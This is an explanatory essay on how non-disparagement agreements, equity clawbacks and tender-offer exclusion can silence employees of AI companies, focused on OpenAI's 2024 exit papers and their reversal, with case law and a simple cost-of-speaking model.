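# Non-disparagement agreements and equity clawbacks as private substitutes for secrecy law

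## How a contract can keep an employee silent

Non-disparagement agreements and equity clawbacks are contract terms that a company can use to discourage current and former employees from speaking about it in public. In a non-disparagement agreement, a person promises not to criticise the company. A clawback lets the company cancel or take back pay that the person has already earned. Companies in many industries use such terms, usually in the papers that staff sign when they join or leave. The terms drew wide attention in the artificial intelligence industry in 2024, when OpenAI admitted that it had threatened departing staff, in their exit papers, with the loss of equity they had already earned, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman ‘genuinely embarrassed’ by OpenAI’s ultra-restrictive NDAs*.

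Employees of AI companies know things about their companies' systems that hardly anyone outside can check, such as how a model did in safety tests or how long the testers had before a release. A government can make it a crime for its officials to disclose what they know, but a company has to rely on contracts, property law and its control over the equity its staff own.

### Pay in shares

Staff at the large AI companies earn a salary and equity, which is a share in the company's ownership or future profits. One form of equity is the stock option, a right to buy shares later at a price the company sets at the start, so the holder gains if the company grows. OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units (PPUs), which are a claim on future profits, instead of ordinary shares.

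Employees earn equity in instalments, a process called vesting. The usual start-up schedule, according to Walker in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, is four years with a one-year "cliff". A new employee owns nothing for the first year, then typically receives a quarter of the grant at once and the rest gradually over the next three years. OpenAI has dropped the cliff, so its recruits can own equity before their first year is over. This is generous, but it also means that someone who quits early, perhaps because of what she saw there, already has something to lose.

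An employee's equity can be worth far more than her savings. OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). TechSpot, citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, puts this at 34 times the typical figure for 18 other big technology companies before they went public. Four years at that rate come to $6 million, while an engineer who saves $50,000 a year from her salary has $200,000 after the same period. A few very large holdings raise this average, so the typical employee has less, but even a tenth of the $6 million would be three times the engineer's savings.

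Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and its registration documents give more detail about employee equity. At the offer price of $83 a share, the options and other equity held by its roughly 5,300 employees were worth nearly $250 billion, according to Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, estimates the average employee's stake at over $40 million. Here too the median is well below the average. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each, which would be about half the staff.

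Equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash because the shares have no public market. Holders who want to sell often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell their equity to investors or back to the company. Goldman (2024) reported that in December 2024 about 400 current and former OpenAI employees were about to be able to sell shares to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, at $210 each.

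These chances to sell shares have since become more frequent. Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), citing figures from the news site The Information, reports at least eight OpenAI share sales in five years, worth more than $9 billion to employees. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares directly from current and former staff, without outside investors, according to Yicai's *OpenAI回购70亿美元员工股份* (2026). OpenAI's staff are therefore not permanently prevented from cashing out. Walker says equity in companies like OpenAI is far easier to sell than equity in an ordinary start-up.

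But the company still decides when employees can sell their shares, and which employees can. Whoever organises a tender offer sets the date, the limits and the list of people who may take part. Goldman describes the SoftBank sale as open to "certain" employees and former staffers. Tax makes the wait worse because, as Wilson notes, employees may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it. An employee who pays this tax and then loses the shares is worse off than if she had never received them.

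A stock market listing loosens this hold gradually. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026) in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, so most of their wealth remained on paper. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but Anthropic reached the market first. Palazzolo raises the question of departures in the newsletter *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* People who can afford to leave can also better afford to talk, since a former employer can reach units on its own books much more easily than money in a bank account.

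### The tools

Suppose a tester leaves an AI company. She knows that a model failed an internal safety test, which nobody outside the company has heard about, and she thinks the management is careless. Several legal tools could keep her silent, and they are easy to confuse because companies often put them in one document.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal confidential information, whether or not it is flattering to the company. It covers the failed test. It does not cover her low view of the management, as long as she can state that view without giving away a secret. NDAs are common across the technology industry, and mostly for dull reasons: a company can hardly show its plans to its own staff if any of them may pass the plans on. They do hold people back, though. IT Brew mentions a 2018 survey of tens of thousands of workers by TeamBlind, an anonymous workplace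 network, in which over 15% said that an NDA had silenced them. (The figure mixes people who kept quiet about a product launch with people who kept quiet about wrongdoing, so it is a weak guide to how much the public misses.)

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover opinions, true statements and facts already public. If a newspaper prints the test result, the NDA has little left to protect, but the clause may still stop the tester from saying that the newspaper is right and the failure was serious. Defamation law generally protects true statements, but a company enforcing the clause does not have to show that the tester was wrong.

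A company that sues an employee for breaking a promise not to disparage it ordinarily has to prove that the remark did harm and put a figure on that harm, which is difficult. The contract can penalize the employee without this proof through a clawback, which cancels or takes back pay or equity she has already earned, or through liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that she owes for each breach. A judge may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely harm, but seeing it in the contract may still deter her from speaking.

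Exit papers often also include a general release, in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, commonly in return for severance pay. The release weakens the employee's bargaining position, though it doesn't directly stop anyone from speaking. Without the release, if the tester believed that the company had pushed her out unlawfully, she could have answered its threats with a claim of her own.

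A contract can require arbitration, in which an arbitrator chosen under the contract, rather than a court, settles disputes privately. There is no jury, the hearing is usually closed to the public, and the loser has very narrow grounds for appeal. The arbitrator can also make an interim award, a temporary order that lasts until the full case is decided. If an employee wants to warn people about a model due for release next month, a temporary order to keep quiet may do as much damage as a permanent one.

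A company can bring a trade-secret claim against an employee who never signed a promise of secrecy. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Even if the tester had refused to sign anything, the company could still sue her for publishing the design of a test that competitors would pay to see. Trade-secret law would not stop her from publishing her opinion of the management.

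The law also limits these tools. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its subject and its recipient. The tester may be protected if she reports the failed test to the right agency, but may not be if she gives the same facts to a newspaper. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal (2026) counts whistleblower protection among the ways to open up algorithms that companies treat as their property.

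### The choice to speak

A simple model helps to show how these tools act on the person. The tester stays silent when

**q × L + C > B**

where

- q is the chance, as she sees it, that the company will act against her,
- L is what she would lose,
- C is the cost of defending herself, even if she wins, and
- B is the worth to her of speaking.

In an invented example, a departing employee has $2 million in vested equity, which her exit papers allow the company to cancel if she criticises it. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it would. A legal defence would cost her $100,000, and she would give up at most $150,000 to make her criticism public. Her expected cost of speaking is $200,000 in lost equity plus $100,000 for the defence, or $300,000. That is twice what speaking is worth to her, so she stays silent.

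Suppose a lawyer tells her that no court would uphold the clause. She may still stay silent, because q is her belief about what the company will do, not her chance of losing in court, and a company can act on an unenforceable clause. A private company may not even need a court, because it keeps the record of who owns its equity. It can strike her units from that record and leave her to sue for their return. If the lawyer's advice halves q to 5%, the left side falls to $200,000, which is still enough to keep her silent. C is unchanged, because in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins.

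She would speak only if q were below (B − C)/L, or 2.5%. If her equity were raised to $10 million and everything else stayed the same, she would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the company would leave her alone, and it is hard to predict a legal department's decisions with that much confidence.

The formula overstates the pressure because it counts the whole of C even when the company never pursues the employee and she has no defence to pay for. If we count C only when the company acts, the threshold in the $2 million example rises from 2.5% to about 7%, and the lawyer's advice would be enough to make her speak. But part of C comes early, because a careful person pays for legal advice before she publishes and sets money aside for a fight. How far a void clause deters her therefore depends a good deal on how much of C she has to find in advance.

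Risk aversion, however, makes the threat of losing equity more effective. Most people whose equity is most of what they own would consider a 10% chance of losing $2 million worse than a certain loss of $200,000, although multiplying q by L treats the two as equal. Many would pay well over $200,000 to avoid the risk. This is why it matters that AI companies pay so heavily in stock, and that the stock can be slow to sell. A tester with the same $2 million spread over savings and a house would have less that her former employer could take away.

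Vague drafting affects q. IT Brew points out that it is often unclear what breaches a non-disparagement clause and whether anyone could enforce it. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that oversees labour rights, sharply restricted such clauses in severance agreements, but its decision did not cover supervisors. The tester and her manager could therefore sign the same agreement with different legal results, and neither would learn this from reading it. Employees who can't tell what a clause prohibits will tend to avoid saying even things it allows.

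B is the loosest of the four terms. Much of the benefit of a warning goes to strangers, and the tester weighs only the part she cares about, while L and C fall on her alone. Speaking can therefore benefit society even when it isn't worth it to her. Some people care enough to speak anyway, such as Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosures set off a series of federal inquiries, and Katyal describes him as one of the first and few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking an NDA. No realistic clause would silence someone with a large enough B, so a clause matters only for people who have something to say and would say it if L and C were small.

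Governments can punish disclosure more harshly than companies can. Releasing classified information, which a government has formally marked as secret, can be a crime. People who have held secret posts may also have to submit their writing for approval before publishing it, a duty called prepublication review. Breaking a contract is not a crime, and a company cannot jail the tester for giving an interview. Can private contracts still keep nearly as many insiders quiet as classification does, about equally important matters?

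## OpenAI's departure papers and the threat to vested equity

In early 2024, people who resigned from OpenAI could keep the equity they had already earned only if they signed a contract promising never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, made the terms public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). On 22 May, Vox published her longer second report together with the main documents.

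### The letter and the release

The termination letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned mostly covers routine matters, such as the last pay cheque, the return of laptops and key cards, and the end of health insurance. A single sentence required employees to sign a release of claims, which OpenAI would supply, within 60 days to keep their vested units. An employee who knew the legal meaning of "release of claims" would have expected to give up her right to sue, and nothing in the letter suggested that she would have to give up more.

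The first paragraph of the General Release lets the employee keep the units she has already vested, which is all she gets for signing. In return, she gives up nearly every claim she might have against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, whether or not she knows of them yet. She also takes on duties that an ordinary release does not contain.

Under paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, the employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no exception for true statements and no end date, which is why Piper described it as a ban for the rest of the employee's life. It also protects OpenAI's directors, staff, lawyers and equity holders, so criticism of an investor could breach it too. The "reasonably calculated" wording narrows the ban somewhat.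 It would hardly cover a complaint to a friend over dinner, though it probably covers a newspaper interview about a failed safety test.

The same paragraph contains a promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, recruits, suppliers or investors, without the "reasonably calculated" limit. A former employee might break this promise by publicly advising engineers to work elsewhere, even without saying anything disparaging.

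Under the release, a former employee could still give information to government agencies, obey court orders and use the rights federal labour law gives to workers who act together. But she gave up any money an agency might win from OpenAI on her behalf. Former staff later complained to the US securities regulator about terms of this kind.

Paragraph 10 required her to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could discuss them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and her immediate family, but she was liable if any of them told someone else. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. The published text is slightly narrower and covers only the terms and the settlement amount. Still, a former employee could hardly explain her silence without revealing a term.

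This secrecy limited what outsiders could learn from people who left. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the OpenAI team working on the control of very powerful AI, at first announced his departure with only the words "I resigned". Readers who didn't know about the clause could not tell whether someone who said so little was being discreet, had no complaints or was bound by a contract. The secrecy also kept employees from sharing their experiences with each other. OpenAI later stated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when people did not sign. Even if this was true, an employee deciding whether to sign in April 2024 had no way to find it out.

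An employee who signed and then criticised the company risked a court order, damages, liability for OpenAI's legal fees and the loss of her units. OpenAI had to establish that she had broken the agreement before she owed the fees or lost the units. An employee who refused to sign had less protection, because she lost her units simply by letting the 60 days run out.

In practice, a departing employee had much less than 60 days to sign, because the release was void unless she signed it within seven. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days, according to Vox. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was going "by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to vested equity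 "egregious and unusual".

The seven-day deadline was probably lawful for most staff. California gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement, and seven calendar days normally include five business days. Under federal law, workers aged 40 or older get 21 days before they give up age discrimination claims, so they could have challenged at least that part of the release. But a week is little time to find a lawyer who understands an unusual form of equity, send over the papers and get an answer.

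### The holding company's agreement

OpenAI's staff held their units through Aestas Management Company, which held units in Aestas, LLC. Each company had its own agreement. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governs Aestas, LLC, but its rules on leaving and vesting also apply to staff who held units through Aestas Management Company. Its 60-day condition is harsher than the letter's. If a former employee did not deliver a general release in time, her units fell to zero as of the day she left, and she had to return any profits the company had paid out on them since then.

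The release also had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI could use those words to justify giving a 25-paragraph contract to an employee who expected a waiver. But the agreement does limit what the company could demand, and the release could not, for example, take away an employee's rights over things the company did after she left.

Another clause allowed the company to cancel a member's vested units when it removed that member on particular grounds. Vox describes this more broadly, as a power over any employee whom the company terminates. Two of the grounds are technical, such as having too many people behind a single holding. The important one covers members removed for cause and those whose continued membership would, in the company's good-faith judgement, be "materially adverse" to its interests. A hostile interview during a funding round might well count as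 materially adverse. It is less clear that the company could have used the clause against someone who had already resigned, because the clause concerns people whom the company removes, and the termination letter treated her as having withdrawn on her last day.

After she left, the company could also buy her out at fair market value whenever it liked. This was much milder than cancellation, but a buyout just before a sharp rise in price would have cost her the gain. She had no right to see the company's books. Once a year she could pay an independent accounting firm to check whether she had received everything due to her, but the accountants could tell her nothing else.

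### Who signed, and what Altman knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that the company had never clawed back vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Altman signed three times on the last page of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice for its members, under a power to sign for them. Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the termination letter. The release was in the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

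Gizmodo took the signatures to suggest that Altman did know. They are good evidence that he had the chance to know but weaker evidence that he did, because chief executives sign long legal documents that others have drafted, and the forfeiture clause is on page 51 of this one. The agreement he signed also mentions only a release of claims, while the ban on criticism appears in a document with Lightcap's name on it. Altman could have known that leavers had to sign a release without knowing what his staff had put into it. This defence does not fit his apology very well, because the apology was about the cancellation of equity, which is in the agreement he signed. Vox asked how the clauses got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

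Kwon's position is harder to defend. The letter he signed is short, and it states the 60-day condition in plain English.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasting and policy. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and he recalls that Altman agreed but little changed. He left on 12 April 2024. Later that year, in the podcast The Cognitive Revolution's episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he said he had gradually lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can). The exit papers did not seem to him like those of a nonprofit devoted to benefiting humanity. He and his wife decided that he would not sign them.

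Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report reprinted by NZ Herald, or about $2 million, according to TIME. In a discussion that simeon_c started on the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million, the family had about $2 million in all and would have had about $300,000 left without the equity.

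In the previous section's model, a person stays silent if q × L + C is greater than B. Here L is $1.7 million, and the table keeps the invented $100,000 for C. The last column allows for risk aversion by assuming, as economists often do, that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. A chance q of falling from $2 million to 15% of that is then as bad as a certain loss of $2 million × (1 − 0.15^q).

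| q | q × L | q × L + C | Certain loss that is equally bad, plus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $85,000 | $185,000 | $281,000 |
| 10% | $170,000 | $270,000 | $446,000 |
| 25% | $425,000 | $525,000 | $855,000 |
| 50% | $850,000 | $950,000 | $1,325,000 |
| 100% | $1,700,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,800,000 |

Risk aversion increases the weight of the threatened loss by the largest proportion when q is low. At q = 10%, it roughly doubles that weight, from $170,000 to $346,000.

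Kokotajlo had no good reason to use a low q, because under the Aestas agreement anyone who did not sign would automatically lose their units. According to NZ Herald, he was prepared to lose all of his. If he did not plan to contest the loss, he had no legal costs to include, and his B was at least $1.7 million, which is more than most people would give up for the chance to criticise a former employer.

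He also had to choose before he knew what he would say. He wrote in the discussion with simeon_c that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI later, was not yet sure what he wanted to say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". Everyone who is given exit papers faces this choice. The equity has a rough price on the day of signing, but the value of speaking depends on what the company does in later years. An employee who leaves on good terms may see little value in criticism, sign the papers, and only later learn something she wants to warn people about.

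After his refusal, he was still bound by the duty of confidentiality he had accepted on joining OpenAI, so he could give his opinion of the company but not reveal its secrets. He could also discuss the exit papers, because he had never agreed to keep them secret.

He told The Cognitive Revolution that he kept his equity in the end. This is weak evidence that the original threat was empty, because OpenAI promised in May, under heavy public pressure, not to cancel anyone's units. If his 60 days began on 12 April, they ran until 11 June, after that promise. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in June without the pressure.

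A more recent resignation shows how much depends on whether equity has vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears about where AI was heading, after four months there and two months before any of his equity would have vested. Leaving meant giving up a great deal of money, but he then had no vested Anthropic equity to lose by speaking. His resignation post drew more than 115 million views. Under OpenAI's departure papers, Kokotajlo could keep his $1.7 million only if he gave up the right to criticise the company.

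### Shutting a holder out of tender offers

One former employee refused to sign the first papers he received and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI's later documents replaced the threat that he would lose his units with a warning that, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale the company organised.

Being excluded from tender offers could be nearly as bad for someone with PPUs as having them cancelled. OpenAI staff could not sell to an outside buyer without the company's written consent. OpenAI (2025) has reminded investors that any transfer without it is void and may even invalidate the equity. Under the Aestas agreement, the manager chose who could sell in each tender offer. The units also carried a claim on profits, but the first page of the agreement warns that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to pay one out. An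 excluded holder would still own her units but would have to wait for a stock market listing, which might never happen.

Suppose she has $2 million in units. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will list its shares in five years with her units still worth $2 million, and otherwise expects nothing. If she wants a 15% annual return for waiting, the units are now worth about $500,000 to her ($2 million × 0.5 ÷ 1.15⁵). Exclusion has cost her about $1.5 million, three-quarters of what she had. Because the company has not cancelled any units, Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity would still be true.

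An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox in May 2024 that former employees had always been eligible to sell their equity at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This covered people who joined a competitor, but it did not rule out excluding someone who refused to sign the departure papers or who criticised the company.

This threat weakens as a listing gets closer. If the holder in the example thought a listing next year was 90% likely, exclusion would cost her about $435,000. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the listing and the waiting period that follows it. He called this a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Yet the day after he left, he said publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and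 advised his former colleagues to sell if they could. Ho had less to fear than people who left in early 2024, because OpenAI had since dropped its non-disparagement clause. In 2024 the company had also told staff that their ability to sell depended on signing. Ho's case suggests that being unable to sell does not by itself keep people quiet, even when their own words might lower the price of their shares.

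### Would the threat have stood up in court?

OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of Piper's first report, and no judge ruled on them. A former employee would have had good arguments against the ban on criticism, but the requirement to sign some kind of release was easier to defend legally.

Her best argument is that OpenAI offered her nothing new in return. A contract needs an exchange, and under California's Civil Code a benefit generally counts toward that exchange only if the person making the promise was not already entitled to it. OpenAI offered departing staff only units that had already vested. The forum post *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* similarly argues that the agreement is "completely unenforceable", because contract law does not let one side impose new terms on the other without giving something in return. Its author had not seen the contracts or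 researched California law.

OpenAI could have replied that she had accepted the units on the condition that she would sign a release to keep them. That is a fair answer for a waiver of claims, but a weaker one for the ban on criticism, which a "general release" does not normally include. If she owed only a waiver, OpenAI had to let her keep the units in exchange for it, and gave nothing for her silence. OpenAI would then have pointed to the words "acceptable to the Company". But if OpenAI could use those words to add any term it liked, vested equity would be worth only what the company later chose to allow. Judges in both California and Delaware expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith.

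California also protects earned pay. An employer there may not make a worker sign away a claim to wages before it has paid them, and it may not take back wages it has already paid. Whether PPUs count as wages is uncertain. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a company keep shares an employee had lost by resigning before they vested, because he had not finished earning them. This suggests that vested equity is earned pay, although OpenAI could have argued that signing the release was the last step in earning it. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under the ban on taking pay back, and allowed IBM to seek repayment of a former California employee's option gains. PPUs are a share of profits that may never arrive, so they seem at least as unlike ordinary wages as options are.

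A California law in force since 2022 gave employees a narrower defence. It requires a non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement to state that the employee may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. Paragraph 14 contains no such statement. But many things that worry AI researchers, such as a hurried safety test, are legal, and the law does not protect people who talk about them.

Delaware law was more favourable to OpenAI, and Aestas is a Delaware company. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie*, decided in January 2024, former partners of a financial firm had lost deferred payments because they went to work for competitors. A lower court refused to enforce the forfeiture, treating it like a ban on competing, which judges uphold only if it is reasonable. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that a ban can stop a person from earning a living, while a forfeiture leaves her free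 to compete if she gives up the money. The court therefore held that judges should enforce such terms unless they find unconscionability, bad faith or other extraordinary circumstances.

That case concerned partners in a limited partnership, who could protect their own interests better than most employees. In December 2024, the same court extended the rule beyond partnerships in *LKQ v. Rutledge*. Robert Rutledge, a plant manager at a car-parts company, had received stock on the condition that he would lose it, and repay what he had made from selling it, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving.

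The reasoning extends easily from competing to speaking. A company could argue that a former employee is free to criticise it but has agreed to lose her equity if she does. In both Delaware cases, however, the employee or partner could read the condition in the original agreement. At OpenAI, the ban on criticism first appeared when people left, in a document that they had a week to sign and could not discuss. A judge might well see this as bad faith. Delaware's courts have also stayed strict about outright bans. Eight days before *LKQ*, in *Sunder Energy v. Jackson*, the Delaware Supreme Court declined to narrow overbroad restrictions on holders of a company's incentive units to make them enforceable.

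Delaware law also probably would not have governed the whole dispute. OpenAI's release chose California law, and people who live and work in California can usually reject a job condition that deprives them of the state's protections. California has long refused to treat a forfeiture as a free choice, at least where competition is concerned. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), its Supreme Court struck down a clause that ended a man's pension because he went to work for a competitor. That decision rests on a statute protecting the right to work, so it would help a former employee only indirectly if OpenAI penalized her for giving an interview.

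A former employee would have found it harder to challenge exclusion from tender offers than cancellation of her units. The Aestas agreement gave the manager an explicit right to choose who could sell, and she would have kept her units if excluded, so she would have struggled to show that the company had taken back her pay. She would have had to argue that OpenAI had used its discretion in bad faith, and her main evidence would have been the letter linking the sale to her signature.

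An employee who had signed would have had to make most of these arguments in private, because OpenAI required arbitration in San Francisco. Each side would pay half the arbitrator's costs, and the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees. Even if the employee won, the next person to leave would probably never have heard about it.

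## OpenAI's reversal and the complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI withdrew its departure terms within a week of Piper's first report. Altman's apology on 18 May 2024 left the signed agreements in force. By 23 May, the company was writing to former staff to release most of them from the ban on criticism, though no court or regulator had ordered it to.

### Six days in May

Piper's report came out on Friday 17 May, and the programmer Willison (2024) quoted its central passage on his blog the same day. The news caused an uproar inside OpenAI, where staff thought of vested units as their own. Current employees could expect to receive the same papers when they left.

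In his apology on Saturday, Altman promised that OpenAI would not cancel the vested equity of people who refused to sign. He told people who had already signed only that they could contact him if the old agreement worried them, and the company would fix it. A former employee who wanted to criticise OpenAI would therefore have had to first tell its chief executive that the agreement was stopping her. The apology did not mention tender offers.

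On 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the company's weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published its second report, with the documents, the same day. That evening OpenAI announced that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from those they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

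The message to former staff followed on Thursday. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message's main promise, that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", which applied whether or not the person had signed.

Publicity probably caused the reversal. Kwon said his team had known about the equity provision for about a month, but OpenAI apologised only after Piper made the terms public, and it released most former staff six days after her first report. Altman said the company had already begun to fix its exit papers, so it might have dropped the threat without Piper's reporting, though new papers would have helped only people who had not left yet.

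OpenAI's weak legal position may have made it easier to drop the terms, but the company had kept them in previous years despite that weakness.

### What the message left in place

OpenAI sent different messages to different former employees, several of whom quoted theirs in replies to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong. In one, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, sent to someone who had left before the company gave out equity, it released the person only from any non-disparagement or non-solicitation clause (a promise not to recruit the company's staff). The release is narrower but firmer, because OpenAI gave up the right to enforce those clauses, whereas it could later change its mind about a stated intention.

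A former employee who had moved to METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, doubted that an email could release people from the non-disparagement terms, because the original agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. The doubt is reasonable, but under California's Civil Code a written release ends an obligation even if the other person gives nothing in return. A judge would also be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone for criticism that OpenAI had told her she was free to make, though she might still have had to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

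The agreement itself had to be kept secret. One person wanted to announce that OpenAI had released them from the ban, then realised that this would reveal the ban's existence. This person wrote to OpenAI's human resources department and received permission to mention it, but others may have said nothing.

The LessWrong post estimates that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and counts only five who had publicly reported their release. It proposes a "canary", a public statement by a former employee that they are not bound by such an agreement. The idea comes from internet companies that state on their websites that they have never received a secret order for user data, and can remove the statement if they receive one. If enough former OpenAI staff announce that they are free to speak, the silence of the others becomes stronger evidence that they are not.

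It would still be weak evidence about any one person. Many people don't want to criticise an old employer or attach their names to a controversy. Piper, who had stayed in touch with former staff, wrote in the same discussion that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get a message but could get a release by asking. The five announcements are therefore a poor guide to how many people remained bound.

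The exception for mutual clauses covered agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the person leaving. It probably affected few people, but they were senior and knew a great deal about how OpenAI's management worked. Piper wrote that they included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had backed the brief removal of Altman in November 2023, and probably the OpenAI leaders who went on to found Anthropic. Such an exception is defensible, since it would be odd to release only one side, but OpenAI could have offered to drop both promises.

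Confidentiality duties also stayed in force, and they matter more for safety warnings. The former employee at METR listed them first among the pressures against criticising AI companies, because they cover anything a person learned inside the company. Even after the release, the tester could not publish the failed safety test.

The same writer put the companies' informal power next. Even without a contract, a company that dislikes a critic can lose interest in joint research, enforce its confidentiality rules against her more strictly or make life harder for her friends who still work there. The writer had not worried about financial penalties and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable criticism. The clause still had some effect, because the writer wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that AI companies would go on sharing confidential information. Someone like this risks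 that reputation by speaking, even with no chance of being sued, and a release from the clause removes the risk.

### Who may sell

The May message promised not to cancel units, but OpenAI still decided who could sell them. In June 2024 it told staff that current and former employees would take part equally in its yearly tender offers, according to Goldman. She also reports that earlier sales had penalised former employees who joined competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI spokesperson's statement to Vox in May that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

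The sale to SoftBank that December treated current and former employees more equally than the earlier sales had, but not fully equally. Each eligible person could sell up to $10 million of stock. If they offered more than SoftBank wanted, current employees had priority, and former employees were guaranteed sales of only $2 million each. This could happen, because OpenAI put the eligible stock at $2 billion and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. A former employee with $10 million in eligible stock might have had to keep $8 million of it. Someone with a holding the size of Kokotajlo's could have sold everything, if the stock was old enough to qualify.

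Former employees have since had larger opportunities to sell their shares. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a plan for current and former employees to sell about $6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) reports that the sale closed that October at $6.6 billion, with more than 600 sellers, about 75 of whom sold the maximum of $30 million each. Former employees were clearly not excluded as a group, but these totals don't show whether OpenAI treated the critics among them like everyone else.

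This uncertainty affects the decision to speak. The invented employee from earlier has $2 million in vested equity, faces a legal bill of $100,000 if she has to defend herself, and would give up at most $150,000 to speak. If the May message leaves her thinking that there is only a 1% chance of losing her units, her expected cost is $120,000 ($20,000 in equity plus the legal bill), so she speaks. But if she also sees a 5% chance that the company will keep her out of future tender offers, which would cost her about $1.5 million, her expected cost rises by $75,000 to $195,000, and she stays silent.

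### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the message, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

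The letter argues that insiders are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments do not oversee the companies effectively. It also argues that ordinary whistleblower law does not help insiders much, because it protects reports of illegal acts and many of the risks that worry them are legal. It makes four requests.

The letter first asks companies not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover excluding people from a tender offer as well as cancelling their equity, so it is wider than OpenAI's promise in May. Second, the letter asks for a way to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Third, it asks for a culture in which staff may also take concerns to the public, as long as they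 protect trade secrets.

The last and most far-reaching request is that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories also want staff to be free to go directly to the public if their company has no adequate anonymous channel. This would let the tester publish her test result in some circumstances. A company has good reason to resist the request, since an employee would be judging for herself whether the internal process had failed, and she could be wrong about that or about the danger. The signatories try to meet this objection by asking staff to use the internal process first, once it exists, and to reveal no more than necessary.

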